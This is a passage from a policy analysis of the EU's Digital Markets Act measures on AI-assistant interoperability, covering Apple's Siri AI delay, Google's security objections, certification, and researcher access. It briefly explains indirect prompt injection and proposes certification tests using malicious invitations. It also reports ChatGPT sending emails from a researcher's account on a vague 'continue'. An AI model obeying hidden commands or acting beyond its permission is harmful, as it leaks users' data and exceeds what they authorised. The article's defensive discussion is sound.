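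The Commission gives a different account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching Siri AI and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He objected that other assistants would not have had an equal chance on iPhones during that time. He also said that Apple had failed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards (Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). Each side accuses the other of neglecting privacy, but neither statement gives enough technical detail for an outsider to judge.

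Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early October, although Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner had discussed the matter on June 30. Van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case and believed Apple was using the delay to pressure the Commission.

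### Security argument or market protection?

The companies' position has a technical basis. An ordinary app does what its code specifies, but an assistant can take instructions from the text it reads. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, somebody hides a command in an email or a web page, and the assistant follows it as if it came from the user. An assistant that can read every app and send messages could then hand over private data. Even without an attacker, an assistant can act on vague permission. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue".

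Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the final measures will let any app ask for microphone, camera and screen data without certification. They also object that users will be able to bypass certification for the restricted features. The second objection seems strong, because a scammer who can talk somebody into making a bank transfer can probably talk them through a settings menu too.

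Other parts of the executives' case are weaker. They warn of "hidden" access to microphones, but the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness as for Google's own services. They also say that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight by Google. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, Google approves those certifiers, can revoke certificates, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Twelve security specialists signed the executives' post, but several work for companies that sell testing or certification, and one of those companies has reviewed Google's Private AI Compute.

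Critics suspect that privacy is an excuse for keeping rivals out. Bologa cites George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, who argues that the incumbents have a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous. The digital-rights group EFF says companies like Apple have "worked hard to resist interoperability requirements". Apple's submission gives these critics some support. Apple also complains in its submission that competitors would get free use of on-device models that cost billions of dollars to develop, which is a reasonable business concern but unrelated to users' privacy. Keeping rivals out can also harm privacy. Bologa points out that a rival might collect less data than Google or do more of its processing on the phone, but it needs the same access to compete.

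Bologa thinks regulators should test the companies' security claims and be prepared to find that some are right, since a danger can be real even when the company citing it has a commercial motive. Regulators should also examine the incumbent's assistant, because a danger that exists in Gemini too is a poor reason to exclude only Gemini's competitors.

It was doubtful whether the Commission could accept a security objection at all. In its 2025 decision on Apple, it reasoned that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access, leaving only the "integrity" of the system. It added that gatekeepers could not exclude other companies just because they did not trust them. But the Android decision introduced certification for five features, a requirement that was not in the April draft. Wolters Kluwer's analysis calls this a contradiction and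 suggests the Commission probably considers AI agents riskier than watches and headphones. If so, the Commission has already done part of what Bologa asks.

The concession leaves Google to judge its own competitors. One condition for certification is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google will have to decide how to test for this. It will also choose the body that hears competitors' appeals.

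Bologa reports that the Commission refused Google's request for restrictions on access to microphones, cameras and screens because rivals need only the access that Google's services have. Google may ask again. The Commission's argument shows that access would be equal, but not that it would be safe. A user can understand why an assistant would listen to a conversation without knowing whether its maker can keep the recording secure. Some certification seems justified, provided that Google's assistant has to pass it too.

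### Would the law have helped in 2020?

France had no law like this to rely on when it asked Apple to open background Bluetooth in 2020, but today it would have a plausible case. In its decision on Apple, the Commission rejected limits on which apps or uses can benefit from a feature that Apple's own products use. But Apple argues that the duty does not cover uses that the gatekeeper does not pursue itself. The Commission would also have to accept that a health ministry is the kind of third party the law is meant to help.

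Speed would have been a bigger problem. The Android proceedings opened on January 27, 2026, and most of the features are due by August 1, 2027, about 18 months later. At that pace, a French request made in April 2020 would have produced results in October 2021, long after the winter wave when the NHS app provided most of its benefit.

The law also cannot make a company offer a feature, as Siri AI shows. It mostly does not address whether apps should be centralized or decentralized, the question that divided cryptographers in 2020. A centralized app could demand the same access as a decentralized one, and its users would have to rely on data-protection law to restrain whoever ran the server.

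### What auditors can and cannot get

The Android decision is meant to help competitors, and the Commission's guide to it does not mention access for researchers. Google must report regularly to the Commission over the next two years on how it is designing and releasing the features, but that reveals little about how often Gemini makes mistakes. Most of these reports will not automatically become public. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the April draft required a publishable version of every report, while the final measures require one only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more.

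The same analysis identifies a less obvious loss. The draft often required Google to provide a particular API, an interface that other programs can call. The final text more often requires only that rivals can achieve a certain result. Anyone can call a documented API and check that it works as described, but establishing whether two assistants get equally good results takes an investigation. The Commission will therefore have to find more of the problems itself.

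The DMA lets the Commission demand data, algorithms and test results, and appoint outside experts and auditors, but only to enforce the DMA. The Commission could check whether ChatGPT can access a calendar as easily as Gemini can, but whether Gemini summarized that calendar correctly is outside the Act's purpose. Gatekeepers must also give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers. This might cover some personalized suggestions, though it would describe the methods and not the error rate.

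The Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study risks to society. Apple's App Store and Google Play are designated as such platforms, so a researcher could ask how they recommend AI apps. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public. A model that summarizes private messages for one person does not do this. Even if the Act covered such models, the companies could not provide the summaries because they never receive them.

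Bologa reports that the Commission's AI Office has also sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information under the AI Act, some about safety and security. The answers may reveal how companies test their models, but they will not include on-device outputs, for the same reason.

The Android decision may nevertheless help auditors by accident. According to Bologa, the six features that need no certification must be open to any app, whatever its purpose. Researchers could build an app that detects AI summaries on the screens of consenting volunteers and compares each one with the original messages. A model on the phone could do the comparison and send the researchers only a count of errors. The Commission also promises a separate process for services other than AI assistants to request the restricted features.

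Such an app would measure the error rate in real use, which laboratory tests cannot do, without relying on the phone maker to choose the question. It could also access everything else on the screen, including messages from people who had never agreed to take part. The volunteers might not be typical users, and the model doing the comparison would also make mistakes. The features are not due until 2027, and European iPhones have no equivalent so far.

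The certification terms offer a more direct route. Bologa proposes testing assistants with a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. Independent certifiers and the Commission would see the detailed results. If these tests became part of the terms, they would also apply to Gemini, because Google's own services must meet the same conditions as their rivals. Google will write the first draft of the terms, and the Commission and other companies can comment on it from February.
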